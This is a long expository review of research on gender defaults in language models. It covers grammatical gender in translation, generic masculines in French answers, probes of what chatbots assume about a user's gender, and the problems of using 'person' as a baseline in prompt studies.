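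The results may not carry over to newer models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, is the newest OpenAI model in the studies that counted gender. It made 65% of its animals masculine, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

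## Languages whose grammar requires a gender

A chatbot writing in English can leave a doctor's gender open throughout a story by using "the doctor" and "they". In French, Spanish or Italian, it would struggle to do this for even one sentence. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) gives the example of "I am a nurse", which in Italian becomes "Io sono un infermiere" for a man and "Io sono un'infermiera" for a woman. Even "I am happy" needs a masculine or feminine adjective ("contento" or "contenta").

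Languages differ in how often they require speakers to specify a gender. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) covers 30 European languages. Ten of them mark gender only on pronouns, like English, or not at all, like Finnish and Turkish. The other 20 also mark it on nouns, adjectives or verbs, though not in every sentence. An Italian can say "I started my own company when I was 18" without revealing their gender, but "I gave up" is "mi sono arreso" for a man and "mi sono arresa" for a woman.

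Few of these languages have an equivalent of "they" that most speakers accept. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, asked native speakers of 42 languages and dialects about guidelines for inclusive writing. Speakers of Welsh, Norwegian and Vietnamese considered neutral wording simple. A Russian speaker found plural pronouns very unnatural for this purpose, and a Croatian speaker compared the effort to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". The official language bodies for Spanish, German and Quebec French discourage the new neutral forms.

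### One doctor, six choices

"The new doctor was tired, so they went home early" can be translated into French with a masculine doctor, as "Le nouveau médecin était fatigué, alors il est rentré tôt chez lui", or with a feminine one, as "La nouvelle médecin était fatiguée, alors elle est rentrée tôt chez elle". The two translations differ in six places.

| English | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
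| the | le | la |
| new | nouveau | nouvelle |
| tired | fatigué | fatiguée |
| they | il | elle |
| went | est rentré | est rentrée |
| home | chez lui | chez elle |

"Médecin" stays the same here, but Spanish has "médico" and "médica", so the noun would be another such place.

The six gendered words involve only one decision, because the later words normally agree with the first. A language model makes that decision when it picks "le" or "la", before it writes "médecin". A researcher who counted every gendered word would count the same decision six times.

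To avoid choosing a gender, the translator has to rewrite the sentence. "Avait sommeil" (was sleepy) and "a quitté le travail tôt" (left work early) fit anyone, but "médecin" still needs a gendered article. "La personne de garde avait sommeil et a quitté le travail tôt" avoids that problem because "la" agrees with "personne", which is feminine even when the person is a man. However, it replaces "the new doctor" with "the person on duty".

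A translator who doesn't know the doctor's gender will usually follow the convention of the generic masculine and write "le nouveau médecin", the same phrase a translator would use if they assumed the doctor was a man. A masculine form is therefore much weaker evidence of a male default than "he" is in a modern English story.

### Generic masculines in French answers

*Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2025) measured how often six models use generic masculines when they answer ordinary questions in French. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B and two from the French company Mistral.

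To find the generic masculines, the researchers built a database of 16,652 French nouns for people and searched the answers for masculine ones. They removed questions and answers that contained names, and questions with phrases such as "my" followed by a noun for a person, because a masculine noun that refers to a particular man is not generic. They then used GPT-4o mini to check each noun in context, because "facteur" can mean a postman or a factor, and "navigateur" a sailor or a web browser. Its decisions closely matched those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.855, where 1 is perfect agreement).

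The first experiment used 10,000 questions and instructions without a generic masculine, such as a question about why some medicines cause weight gain. On average, 27.6% of the answers contained a generic masculine. The second experiment used 4,556 questions and instructions that did contain one, such as a question about how to become a lifeguard ("sauveteur"), and the average rose to 78.6%.

Much of this rise comes from what the questions are about. An answer about becoming a lifeguard almost has to mention someone, but an answer about weight gain may not. Among answers that mention people, the average over the six models is 73% in the first experiment and 95% in the second. The wording of the question still seems to matter, but less than it would appear from the overall figures.

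Inclusive forms, such as "il ou elle" (he or she) and "vendeur(euse)" (salesman or saleswoman), appeared in under 1% of each model's answers in the first experiment. In the second, only Llama 3 8B exceeded 1%, at 2.1%. Llama also sometimes added the feminine ending to words that didn't refer to people. Neutral words such as "personne" (person) were more common, appearing in 9% to 20% of answers, depending on the model and the experiment.

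"Utilisateur", the usual French translation of "user", was the second most frequent generic masculine in the first experiment, with 1,057 uses, compared with 301 for "médecin" ("doctor"). Because "utilisateur" is grammatically masculine, it gives readers a gender cue that "user" doesn't.

The models used generic masculines about as often as people do. Doyen and Todirascu also examined two collections of answers by French speakers and found generic masculines in 23% of the answers in one and 31% in the other. Among the answers that mentioned people, the figures were 74% and 73%, almost the same as the models' average. We would expect this if the models had simply learned the convention, so it isn't evidence that they represent the people they write about as men.

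### Convention or assumption?

Readers may picture men even when a writer uses the masculine only because it is the convention for mixed groups. In a 2008 experiment by Gygax and colleagues, French and German speakers tended to take masculine plurals to mean men, even for jobs with a feminine stereotype. English speakers, whose nouns have no grammatical gender, followed the stereotypes instead.

In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave language models a sentence about a group, such as athletes waiting on some steps, followed by a second sentence that stopped after "some of the". They then compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. In English, Qwen2.5 mostly matched the gender of the first sentence, but after a neutral word such as "athletes", "men" was three times as likely as "women".

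The one German model tested preferred "Männer" (men) whatever came before, even after a feminine noun such as "Akademikerinnen" (female academics). Its preference for men after the generic masculine "Akademiker" therefore can't be due to the masculine form alone. But replacing the masculine with an inclusive form such as "Akademiker:innen" made words for women and neutral words more likely, which suggests that the model doesn't treat the masculine purely as a convention for people of any gender. The feminine ending "-innen" in the inclusive forms may account for part of the change.

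### Translating sentences without a gender

The convention in these languages calls for the masculine whenever a person's gender is unspecified, so a feminine form in a translation can reveal more about a model than a masculine one. A model that makes the doctor masculine and the nurse feminine is probably inferring gender from the job.

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues took English sentences about people in various jobs and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". One altered sentence was "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Three models translated the sentences into Italian, and a program identified the gender of the word for the job. The researchers also tested the original sentences, in which the pronoun gives the person's gender.

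| Model | Masculine, of gendered translations of "they" sentences | Correct for men | Correct for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 80.8% | 23.3% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 78.4% | 22.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 72.9% | 52.0% |

The first column leaves out translations in which the program found no gender, while the other two count them as errors.

Convention could account for all the masculine forms in the first column, but not for why Llama 2 gave the correct feminine form for fewer than a quarter of the women. Because the English sentence contained "she", a translator following only the convention would have used the feminine. Llama 2's preference for the masculine must therefore have another source as well, such as how common masculine job titles are in its training text.

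The three models also allow a comparison before and after tuning, which Chen and colleagues' English stories did not. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on translations and other text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase tuned on translation instructions. The further training barely changed the masculine share, but the tuning lowered it by about ten points. The tuning didn't produce the female lean that many chat models show in English stories.

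Rescigno and colleagues also tested TowerInstruct on translating sentences from an existing collection into Italian. When the English left a person's gender open and the Italian translation specified it, the model used the masculine in 215 of 250 cases (86%). Some of these may have been sensible guesses from names, because the researchers counted most named people as having no stated gender.

In one of these translations, TowerInstruct changed a person's gender halfway through. It translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word for "dry" ("asciutta") and a masculine one for "nice" ("il bravo"). A human translator with a particular man or woman in mind would be unlikely to do this. A model can evidently choose a gender for one word without using it for other words about the same person.

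Basque allows a more natural test because its pronouns have no gender, so researchers don't need to edit them. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate 1,827 Basque sentences about people at work into Spanish. All but one of the systems also translated them into French. All the systems favoured masculine job titles. The masculine form of "housekeeper" was the most overrepresented, although 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque labour statistics are women. "Nurse" was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine.

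In Spanish, GPT-5 tended to use feminine forms more often for jobs with a higher share of women (a correlation of 0.49), and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern more weakly (0.19). Strict use of the generic masculine would have produced no feminine forms and therefore no correlation, so GPT-5 seems to combine that convention with associations between jobs and gender.

### "Die Person" and "der Mensch"

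The two everyday German nouns for a person, the feminine "die Person" and the masculine "der Mensch", apply equally to men and women. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) used both nouns in six prompts that asked for a text about somebody without suggesting a gender. They collected about 2,000 texts from each of eight models.

Four models wrote mostly about women and four mostly about men. Claude 3 Haiku had the strongest skew, and 93% of its characters were women. In 53% to 80% of the texts, depending on the model, the character's gender matched the grammatical gender of the noun in the prompt.

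These two results make it possible to estimate what each model did with each noun. Let F be the overall share of women and G the share of texts that match the noun. If half the prompts used each noun, then

women after "Person" = F + G − 0.5

women after "Mensch" = F − G + 0.5

For GPT-4o mini, F is 0.64 and G is 0.80, which gives 94% women after "Person" and 34% after "Mensch".

| Model | Women overall | Matches with the noun | Women after "Person" (estimate) | Women after "Mensch" (estimate) |
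|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 93% | 53% | 96% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 77% | 98% | 44% |
| Euro | 70% | 57% | 77% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 80% | 94% | 34% |
| Uncensored | 38% | 79% | 67% | 9% |
| Sauerkraut | 29% | 56% | 35% | 23% |
| Occiglot | 29% | 66% | 45% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28% | 65% | 43% | 13% |

On these estimates, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Uncensored favour women with "Person" and men with "Mensch", so a researcher who tested only one noun would miss the reversal. Claude favours women with either noun.

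Grammar may not be the only reason for the difference between "Mensch" and "Person". Their English counterparts, "human being" and "person", have no grammatical gender, yet in Balestri's test OpenAI's image model drew men much more often for "human being" than for "person". The German words may differ in similar ways. The count could also exaggerate the effect, because German pronouns agree with the noun's grammatical gender, so a writer can refer to "die Person" as "sie", which also means "she", even if the person is a man. Gnadt and colleagues assigned a gender only when a count of gendered words and a language model agreed, but "sie" could mislead both. In a check of 240 texts, the method was right 95% of the time.

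In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a noun's grammatical gender affects the gender of people in generated images. They chose 200 nouns in French, Spanish, German, Italian and Russian whose grammatical gender conflicts with gender stereotypes, such as "une sentinelle", a feminine French word for a guard. Three image models generated pictures of people from prompts containing these nouns and from English translations. For the masculine nouns, 73% of the people were men, compared with 22% in English. For the feminine nouns, 38% were women, compared with 28% in English.

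Both shifts follow the grammar, but one is 51 points and the other is 10. The models may also draw more men in general when the prompt is in one of these languages, which would increase the first shift and reduce the second. If the two effects add up, grammar accounts for about 30 points and the general lean towards men for about 20.

### A masculine base rate for each language

Differences in grammar also make it hard to compare stereotypes across languages. For EuroGEST, Rowe and colleagues collected sentences linked to 16 stereotypes, such as that women are neat or that men are leaders. Each sentence has a masculine and a feminine version. In Slovak, "I am emotional" is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. Where a sentence shows no gender, the researchers add a phrase such as "he said" or "she said".

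They then calculate the probability a language model assigns to each version, averaged over its tokens so that longer sentences aren't at a disadvantage. The masculine score is the masculine version's probability divided by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the model assigns both versions the same probability.

A score above 0.5 doesn't necessarily reflect a stereotype, because models tend to prefer masculine forms in general. These forms are more common in the training text and often take fewer tokens, and the size of the preference varies by language and model. Suppose a model's usual masculine score is 0.75 in one language and 0.60 in another, and its average scores for sentences about being neat are 0.60 and 0.45. Both are 0.15 below the usual level, so the stereotype linking neatness with women is equally strong in both languages, even though the first score is above 0.5 and the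 second is below it.

Rowe and colleagues estimate this usual level by averaging the scores for seven stereotypes about women and seven about men, so that the two sets roughly cancel out. They call the result a proxy, and it assumes the two sets are equally strong. If the stereotypes about women are stronger in a model, the estimate will be too low. One of the 16 stereotypes, that men are sexual, even tended to produce feminine scores.

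Subtracting the base rate also removes any male default. A model with a base rate of 0.9, which strongly prefers masculine forms, can have the same stereotype scores as one with a base rate of 0.5, which has no preference. The base rate is more relevant to the male default, but it combines the effects of the generic masculine, the number of tokens in each form and any assumption that people are men.

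## What chatbots assume about the user

A chatbot with a male default would treat the person typing as a man when it doesn't know their gender. An Italian chatbot welcoming such a user has to choose between the masculine "benvenuto" and the feminine "benvenuta". The choice also comes up in English, such as when someone asks what to wear to a wedding or requests a story about "me".

Researchers have studied what gender a chatbot assumes by examining the model's internals and by comparing the answers that different users get. Asking the chatbot directly reveals little, because it usually replies that it doesn't have that information.

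### Reading the model's activations

A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. They take conversations in which they know the user's gender and fit one weight for each number in the list. The probe multiplies the numbers by their weights, adds up the products and converts the total, z, into a probability:

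p(woman) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives 50%, a total of 1 gives 73% and a total of −3 gives about 5%.

An accurate probe shows that the model's activations contain information about gender, but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers can shift the activations in the direction the probe associates with women or men and see whether the answers change.

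Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found a representation of the user's gender in a chat version of Llama 2 and altered it. They had language models write 2,400 conversations with a male or female user, added the words "I think the gender of this user is" to each, and trained a probe to predict the user's gender from the activations at the end of that phrase. The best probe correctly classified 94% of the conversations set aside for testing. Shifting the activations also changed the model's answers. For 93% of 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, GPT-4 could tell which answer the researchers had steered towards a woman and which towards a man.

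Nineteen people then asked the chatbot about a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. For two of these tasks, a dashboard showed them what the probes inferred about them. The probes became steadily more accurate for men as the conversations went on, but improved little for women. Over all turns, the probes were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. These figures combine gender with age and education, so they don't show how accurate the gender probe was. But of the six women with more than four turns, the gender probe classified three as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had written "I don't own any dresses".

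These mistakes look more like stereotyping than a male default, since the dashboard started at "unknown" and the women had all given some cue. The chatbot also suggested dresses to a man who hadn't mentioned his gender. With so few participants, even the difference between men and women could be due to chance.

The probe could also have learned the stereotype from its training conversations, since a language model playing a female user may well bring up dresses more often than camping. This could have happened even if Llama 2 made no such assumption about real users.

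### When the user gives nothing away

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) avoided this problem by using templates for the users' messages. Each conversation began with a greeting that either stated the user's gender or gave no personal details, followed by six requests for advice or recommendations. Some conversations mentioned things associated with one gender, such as beer or clothing design, while others mentioned only neutral ones, such as bread, water and watching films.

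The neutral conversations without personal details come closest to the case of a user about whom the model has no information. The researchers ran 250 of them with each of three open models and measured the assumed gender in four ways. They trained a probe on the greetings alone, with "no information" as a possible output. They checked which gender word was most likely after "I think the gender of this user is". They also asked "What is my gender?" and five indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user's favourite hobby, and counted the answers to the indirect questions that mentioned only one gender.

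The published tables give the results for conversations on stereotyped topics and how much they differ from those for neutral topics. Subtracting this difference from the stereotyped results gives the neutral results.

| Measure after a neutral conversation | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: man | 60.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Probe: woman | 35.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Likeliest word: male | 25.2% | 0.0% | 84.8% |
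| Likeliest word: female | 76.4% | 100.0% | 16.4% |
| Indirect answers mentioning only men | 19.8% | 7.7% | 20.9% |
| Indirect answers mentioning only women | 20.4% | 18.2% | 9.0% |

Some of the word shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because of ties. When asked directly, none of the models said the user was a man or a woman.

The models do not share a male default. OLMo leans male in its word probabilities and its indirect answers, while Llama leans female in both. For Gemma, the probe leans male, the word probabilities lean female, and the answers are evenly split.

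Gemma's probe gives the table's strongest evidence for a male default, but it isn't very reliable. Neplenbroek and colleagues note that its results became more random as the conversations went on. A probe for age, trained in the same way, classified all of these users as children, although they had only talked about things like bread and films. OLMo's probe was right only 44% of the time by the end of the conversation even when users had stated their gender, so its failure to find a gender for the others means little. Llama's probe was still right 94% of the time, so its "no information" result is more believable.

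The word probabilities exaggerate small differences, much as a temperature of 0 does, so Llama's 100% may reflect only a slight preference for "female". Llama also seems to favour the word "female" regardless of the user. After neutral conversations with users who had introduced themselves as men, "female" was still the most likely word 36% of the time, even though the probe classified 93% of those users as men.

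The indirect answers are closest to what users see. Most answers mentioned both genders or neither. Among those that mentioned only one gender, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's mentioned women. The researchers used only six neutral items, so the 250 conversations were much alike and provide weaker evidence than 250 varied ones would.

The topic of a conversation can outweigh any default a model has about the user's gender. When users brought up things associated with women, the share of Gemma's answers that mentioned only women rose from 20% to 40%. Even when women stated their gender, Llama's probe classified them as men 38.6% of the time after they talked about things associated with men.

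A model can also have a strong assumption about the user that rarely shows in its answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, examined a version of Gemma that researchers had trained to assume a female user. They gave 1,000 real prompts to this version and to the original, then used two automated methods to look for differences. Neither method found the assumption. Few of the prompts gave it a chance to appear, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently. The other answers didn't necessarily assume a man, since an answer can give no sign of the user's gender. Because this version was specially trained, the test doesn't measure ordinary Gemma's default, but it shows that a search through everyday answers can miss an assumption about the user's gender.

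### Users cast as characters

Character.AI members create chatbots for one another, and the greetings they write for them often give the user a role before the user types anything. One popular greeting begins "You and Rin have been dating for a while". Lee and Joseph (2025) collected 2.1 million English greetings for *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. They had two graduate students who did not know the purpose of the task compare the user with the other characters in a random sample of the greetings.

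The students judged the user to be more feminine than the other characters in 33.3% of cases and less feminine in 9.7%. They judged the user to be less powerful in 42.8% and more powerful in 16.8%. An automated analysis of how the greetings described "you" and the other characters found a similar pattern. Users were often "a new student" or "alone", while other characters were "rude" or "cold".

So the male default doesn't apply to every kind of user. Relationship drama with boyfriends and husbands is one of the site's most popular themes, and its writers may expect mostly women to read it. Similarly, the designers in Sim and colleagues' experiment imagined more women using social media than a security system. But the percentages don't show how many users the greetings cast as women, since a "you" of no stated gender may already seem more feminine next to a jealous boyfriend.

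The greetings also reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them, not those of the model. But the model continues from the greeting, so it may still treat a user who says nothing about themselves as the boyfriend's girlfriend.

### Names and writing style

A mistaken assumption about gender matters more if men and women get different answers. Three participants in the dashboard study by Chen, Wu and colleagues said the chatbot's answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. OpenAI researchers tested for such differences on a much larger scale in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). They generated new answers to the opening messages of real ChatGPT conversations as if the user had a name typical of women or of men.

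The same message can produce different answers even for the same name, so comparing one answer for Mary with one for John proves little. Suppose someone asks for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women get the education answer with probability p and men with probability q, a random pair of answers fits the stereotype with probability p(1 − q) and reverses it with probability q(1 − p). Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the second from the first:

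p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

If both names get the education answer half the time, 25% of pairs fit the stereotype, but the net score is zero.

GPT-4o judged whether pairs of answers reflected a harmful stereotype, and its ratings for gender agreed well with people's. On a random sample of English prompts, the net rate was below 0.1% for all the models tested. Stories had the highest rates, with GPT-3.5 Turbo above 2% and the newer models below 1%. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly between men's and women's names. Before the last stage of tuning, the net rates were roughly three to twelve times as high.

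The user's name may also slightly affect the gender of fictional characters. GPT-4o compared pairs of stories by GPT-4o mini to judge which was more likely to use female pronouns for the main character. It picked the one written for a woman 52.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. But GPT-4o tended to find differences that people didn't see, so the true effect could be smaller.

A user's writing style may affect a chatbot's answers more than a name does. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one using features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other with those features removed. Across four models, the first style tended to produce answers that were less formal and easier to read.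 Adding "Sign off as" followed by a man's or woman's name had virtually no effect.

Van Koevering and Field suggest, on indirect evidence, that models may treat style as a sign of gender. A probe on a small Llama model could tell the two styles apart 98.8% of the time, but it may just have detected words like "maybe" and "we". A probe for the gender of the sign-off name reached only 71.7%, and the researchers describe the model's representations of style and name as largely independent. If the model treated hedging as a sign that the user was a woman, those representations should overlap more. The simpler explanation is that a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" invites a chattier answer, whatever the user's gender.

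This would still disadvantage some women if they write this way more often and want formal documents. The researchers also defined the men's style largely by the absence of features such as hedges and tag questions, which makes it the unmarked one. Those features are rare in real prompts, so someone who types a short, plain request is already writing in much the same style.

### The unnamed user

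These comparisons of names and styles show whether men and women get different answers, but not which of those answers an unnamed user gets. If ChatGPT gives the education answer to 60% of women and 40% of men, it might give that answer to 60% of unnamed users, 40%, or some other share. Eloundou and colleagues report that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats, so the user was unnamed in most of them.

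The direct test of a male default would give the same requests to a chatbot three times, once with no information about the user, once for a man and once for a woman. If u, m and w are the shares of answers with some feature in the three cases, then

(u − w) / (m − w)

is 1 when the chatbot treats unnamed users exactly like men and 0 when it treats them exactly like women. Suppose it suggests a dress to 60% of women, no men and 15% of unnamed users. The result is (15 − 60) / (0 − 60), or 0.75, which is closer to its treatment of men. Researchers would also need to read the answers, because 0.5 could mean that half the unnamed users got a woman's answer or that the chatbot had given everyone something in between.

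None of the studies discussed here makes this comparison for the advice itself. The figures from Neplenbroek and colleagues allow a limited version of it for Gemma, based on the gender words in its indirect answers after neutral conversations.

| What the user had said | Answers mentioning only men | Answers mentioning only women |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a man" or similar | 56.5% | 0.6% |
| "I'm a woman" or similar | 0.0% | 52.0% |
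| Nothing about gender | 19.8% | 20.4% |

By this measure, Gemma doesn't treat an unknown user as a man. But the split could be even because Gemma favors "she" in some answers, such as the stories, and "he" in others, such as the social media profiles. The count also includes only explicit words for men and women, so an answer that recommended a tuxedo without mentioning men would not count as male.

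## What happens when "person" is the baseline in a prompt study

To find out how the word "woman" changes a chatbot's answers, many researchers also run the same prompt with "person" or "user" instead, or with no description at all, and compare the answers. These baseline prompts name no group, so the comparison depends partly on which group the model assumes by default.

### Measuring caricature

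*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) used a "person" baseline to test simulations, in which a language model writes as if it belonged to some group. Social scientists had begun to use simulations to reproduce surveys and experiments, but Cheng et al. suspected that many were caricatures, which exaggerate a group's supposed traits instead of responding to the topic.

In their main experiment, GPT-4 wrote 100 replies to each prompt of the form "A woman posted the following comment on health to an online forum". The researchers varied the topic and used 14 groups defined by gender, race, age or politics. They also made two kinds of comparison text. For the "default persona", they kept the topic but replaced "a woman" with "a person". For the "default topic", they kept "a woman" but named no topic.

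They first checked whether the woman's posts about health differed from the person's, a property they call individuation. They turned each post into an embedding, trained a classifier on 80% of the posts to tell the two kinds apart, and tested it on the remaining 40. Both kinds were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Higher accuracy means that the posts differ, but it doesn't show that they are caricatures, since groups may really have different views on a topic.

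The researchers therefore also measured exaggeration. A statistical test picked out the words that distinguished a group's posts without a topic from a person's posts on the topic. For women and holidays, the group's words included "vacuum", "cleaner" and "skin", and the topic's words included "traditions", "family" and "celebrate". The researchers averaged the embeddings for each set of words and subtracted the topic's average from the group's. This gave them an axis that runs from the topic to the group. They calculated each post's cosine similarity to the axis, averaged the results and put them on a common scale:

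exaggeration = (s − p) / (g − p)

Here s is the similarity of the simulation (a woman on holidays), p is that of the default persona (a person on holidays), and g is that of the default topic (a woman on nothing in particular). A score of 0 means the woman keeps to the topic as closely as the person does, and a score of 1 means she writes as she would with no topic.

In these 2023 results, men and women had the lowest exaggeration scores of any kind of group, and their posts were the hardest to tell from those written as a "person". Nonbinary people had some of the highest scores. When asked for a nonbinary person's comment on how to read guitar music, GPT-4 wrote about self-expression and how accepting guitarists are. The comments it wrote as men thanked a guide's writer for the clear instructions. The pattern was similar when GPT-4 answered survey questions after a short description such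 as "I am a man". General topics such as health also produced more exaggeration than specific ones.

The low scores for women don't mean that GPT-4 avoided stereotypes. When the prompt gave no topic, GPT-4 had women review vacuum cleaners and men review laptops. A woman's post about holidays gets a low score unless it sounds like a vacuum cleaner review, which is easy to avoid. A nonbinary person's posts without a topic were about gender identity, which is easier to work into a comment on guitars or cars. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang acknowledge that low-scoring texts can still contain stereotypes, and give the vacuum cleaner as an example.

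The paper also warns that "person" and "user" are not true defaults. Its baseline applies to one model in one context, and it notes that English speakers often conflate "person" with "man". If GPT-4 did the same, the comparison would treat men and women differently.

### When the baseline moves

When "person" is the baseline, the measured distances for men and women depend on how many of the "person" texts are about each. Suppose researchers could place texts on a scale, with texts about men at 0 and texts about women at 1. If 70% of a model's "person" texts are about men and the rest are about women, the baseline is 0.3. Women are then 0.7 from the baseline and men 0.3, but this doesn't show that the model treats women as more than twice as unusual. If a second model writes the same texts about men and women as the first, and 93% of its "person" texts are about women, as Claude 3 Haiku's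 were in German, women are 0.07 from the baseline and men 0.93.

A classifier can also separate "person" texts from "woman" texts more accurately than from "man" texts just because most "person" texts are about men. Suppose that texts about men and women are always easy to tell apart, and that "person" texts describe women just as "woman" texts do and men just as "man" texts do. Given 100 "woman" texts and 100 "person" texts, with 70 of the "person" texts about men, the classifier does best by labeling every text about a woman "woman" and every text about a man "person". It then correctly labels all the "woman" texts and 70 of the "person" texts, or 85% of the total. With "man" texts in place of the "woman" texts, it does no better than 65%.

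| "Person" texts about women | Distance from women | Distance from men | Accuracy, "woman" or "person" | Accuracy, "man" or "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 | 85% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 93% | 0.07 | 0.93 | 53.5% | 96.5% |

The two accuracies in each row add up to 150%, the highest total possible if "person" is a blend of men's and women's texts. The total is lower if those texts overlap. In the survey experiment, the classifier averaged more than 95% for every group, so the total for men and women was over 190%. GPT-4's "person" was therefore not such a blend, and its answers must have differed from both the men's and the women's in some other way. Perhaps GPT-4 kept referring to the description in its prompt, so that the men mentioned being men and the women mentioned being women.

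The forum posts are different, because both men and women were hard to distinguish from "a person". Their posts must have had a good deal in common, so a skewed baseline could distort the comparison less. It is hard to say how much less, because the published results don't include the share of men among the posters. Many posts may not reveal the poster's gender anyway, since someone praising a laptop's battery has no reason to mention it.

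A shift in the baseline also changes the exaggeration score. Suppose that the simulation has a similarity of 0.30, the default topic 0.50 and the default persona 0.10. The score is

(0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.50

If the default persona moves to 0.20, the score falls to

(0.30 − 0.20) / (0.50 − 0.20) ≈ 0.33

The group's own posts have not changed, but they now seem a third less exaggerated. At 0.30, the default persona would match the simulation and the exaggeration would disappear.

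This calculation unrealistically keeps the axis fixed, even though the researchers also used the person's posts to choose the words that define it. If the model's "person" wrote more about cleaning, "vacuum" might no longer distinguish women's posts and could drop out of the list. The axis would then point in a different direction, and all three similarities would change. To find the full effect, researchers would have to replace the baseline texts and repeat the whole procedure.

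A successful replication doesn't settle the matter. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian et al., 2025) rebuilt the test with GPT-3.5 as one of ten benchmark tasks. Its scores differed from the original ones by 0.06 on average, and shuffling the answers at random raised that difference to 0.23. But it kept the same default persona, so any distortion the persona caused would have carried over. It also sorted both sets of scores before comparing them, so men and women could have swapped places without increasing the difference.

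### Comparing women with men

*Marked Personas*, which Cheng wrote with Durmus and Jurafsky in the same year, uses named groups as its baseline instead of "person". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described imaginary people from 15 combinations of race and gender, such as an Asian woman or a White man. The researchers treated White people and men as the unmarked groups and looked for words that distinguished the descriptions of other groups from theirs. A word counted as typical of Black women only if it was significantly more common in descriptions of them than in descriptions of White people and, separately, than in descriptions of men.

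Words that distinguished women included "petite", "delicate" and "beauty". Those for nonbinary people included "identity", "norms" and "expectations", much like the forum posts. For GPT-3.5, "independent" distinguished women but no other gender, which the researchers suspect was a side effect of attempts to remove stereotypes. A comparison with "a person" could have missed this if most of the people GPT-3.5 described by default had been independent women, because the word would have been about as common in the baseline.

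The researchers chose men and White people as the baseline because earlier studies, including one by Bailey and colleagues, had found them to be the default in web text. Later chat models often have a different default, so the term "unmarked" might no longer fit, but the comparison is still valid. Every prompt named a group, so the baseline contains descriptions of men even if the model would usually write about women. With two groups, the choice of baseline doesn't matter much, since swapping it only reverses the direction of each difference. It matters more with a third group, because descriptions of nonbinary people may differ from those of men in one way and from those of women in another.

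A little algebra shows what each design can measure. Let w be the share of women in "person" texts and d the difference between texts about women and texts about men when the prompt mentions neither. Mentioning a gender may also change a text, by a for "woman" and by b for "man". Then

woman − person = (1 − w)d + a

man − person = −wd + b

woman − man = d + a − b

The share of women, w, appears in both comparisons with "person" but not in the direct comparison of women and men, so a model's default can't distort that one.

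But the direct comparison can miss an effect that mentioning either gender has. If mentioning any gender makes a model write about gender to the same degree, a and b are equal and cancel out. *Marked Personas* can show that GPT-4 describes women as more petite than men, but not whether GPT-4 mentions looks more often for both than it would for an unspecified person. It also can't show which of the two the model treats as ordinary, because the researchers had to decide that in advance.

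A comparison with "person" can reveal the shared effect. In the *CoMPosT* survey answers, for example, the classifier could tell both men's and women's answers from a person's more than 95% of the time, which no comparison between men and women would have shown. But comparing with "person" also mixes the shared effect with the model's default. If women's texts are 0.7 away from the baseline, the cause might be a 70% male default with no effect of the label, or a balanced default with an effect of 0.2.

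### The case for "person"

Despite these problems, there is a strong argument for using "person" as the baseline, because people use the word in their prompts. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a story about a person gets the model's default, whatever it is. If adding "woman" turns a story about a bank robbery into one about balancing work and family, the user will notice that change rather than the difference between a story about a woman and one about a man. A researcher who wants to know how the label affects the response to an ordinary prompt has to start with one. Balancing the baseline would replace the model's default with something few users ever see.

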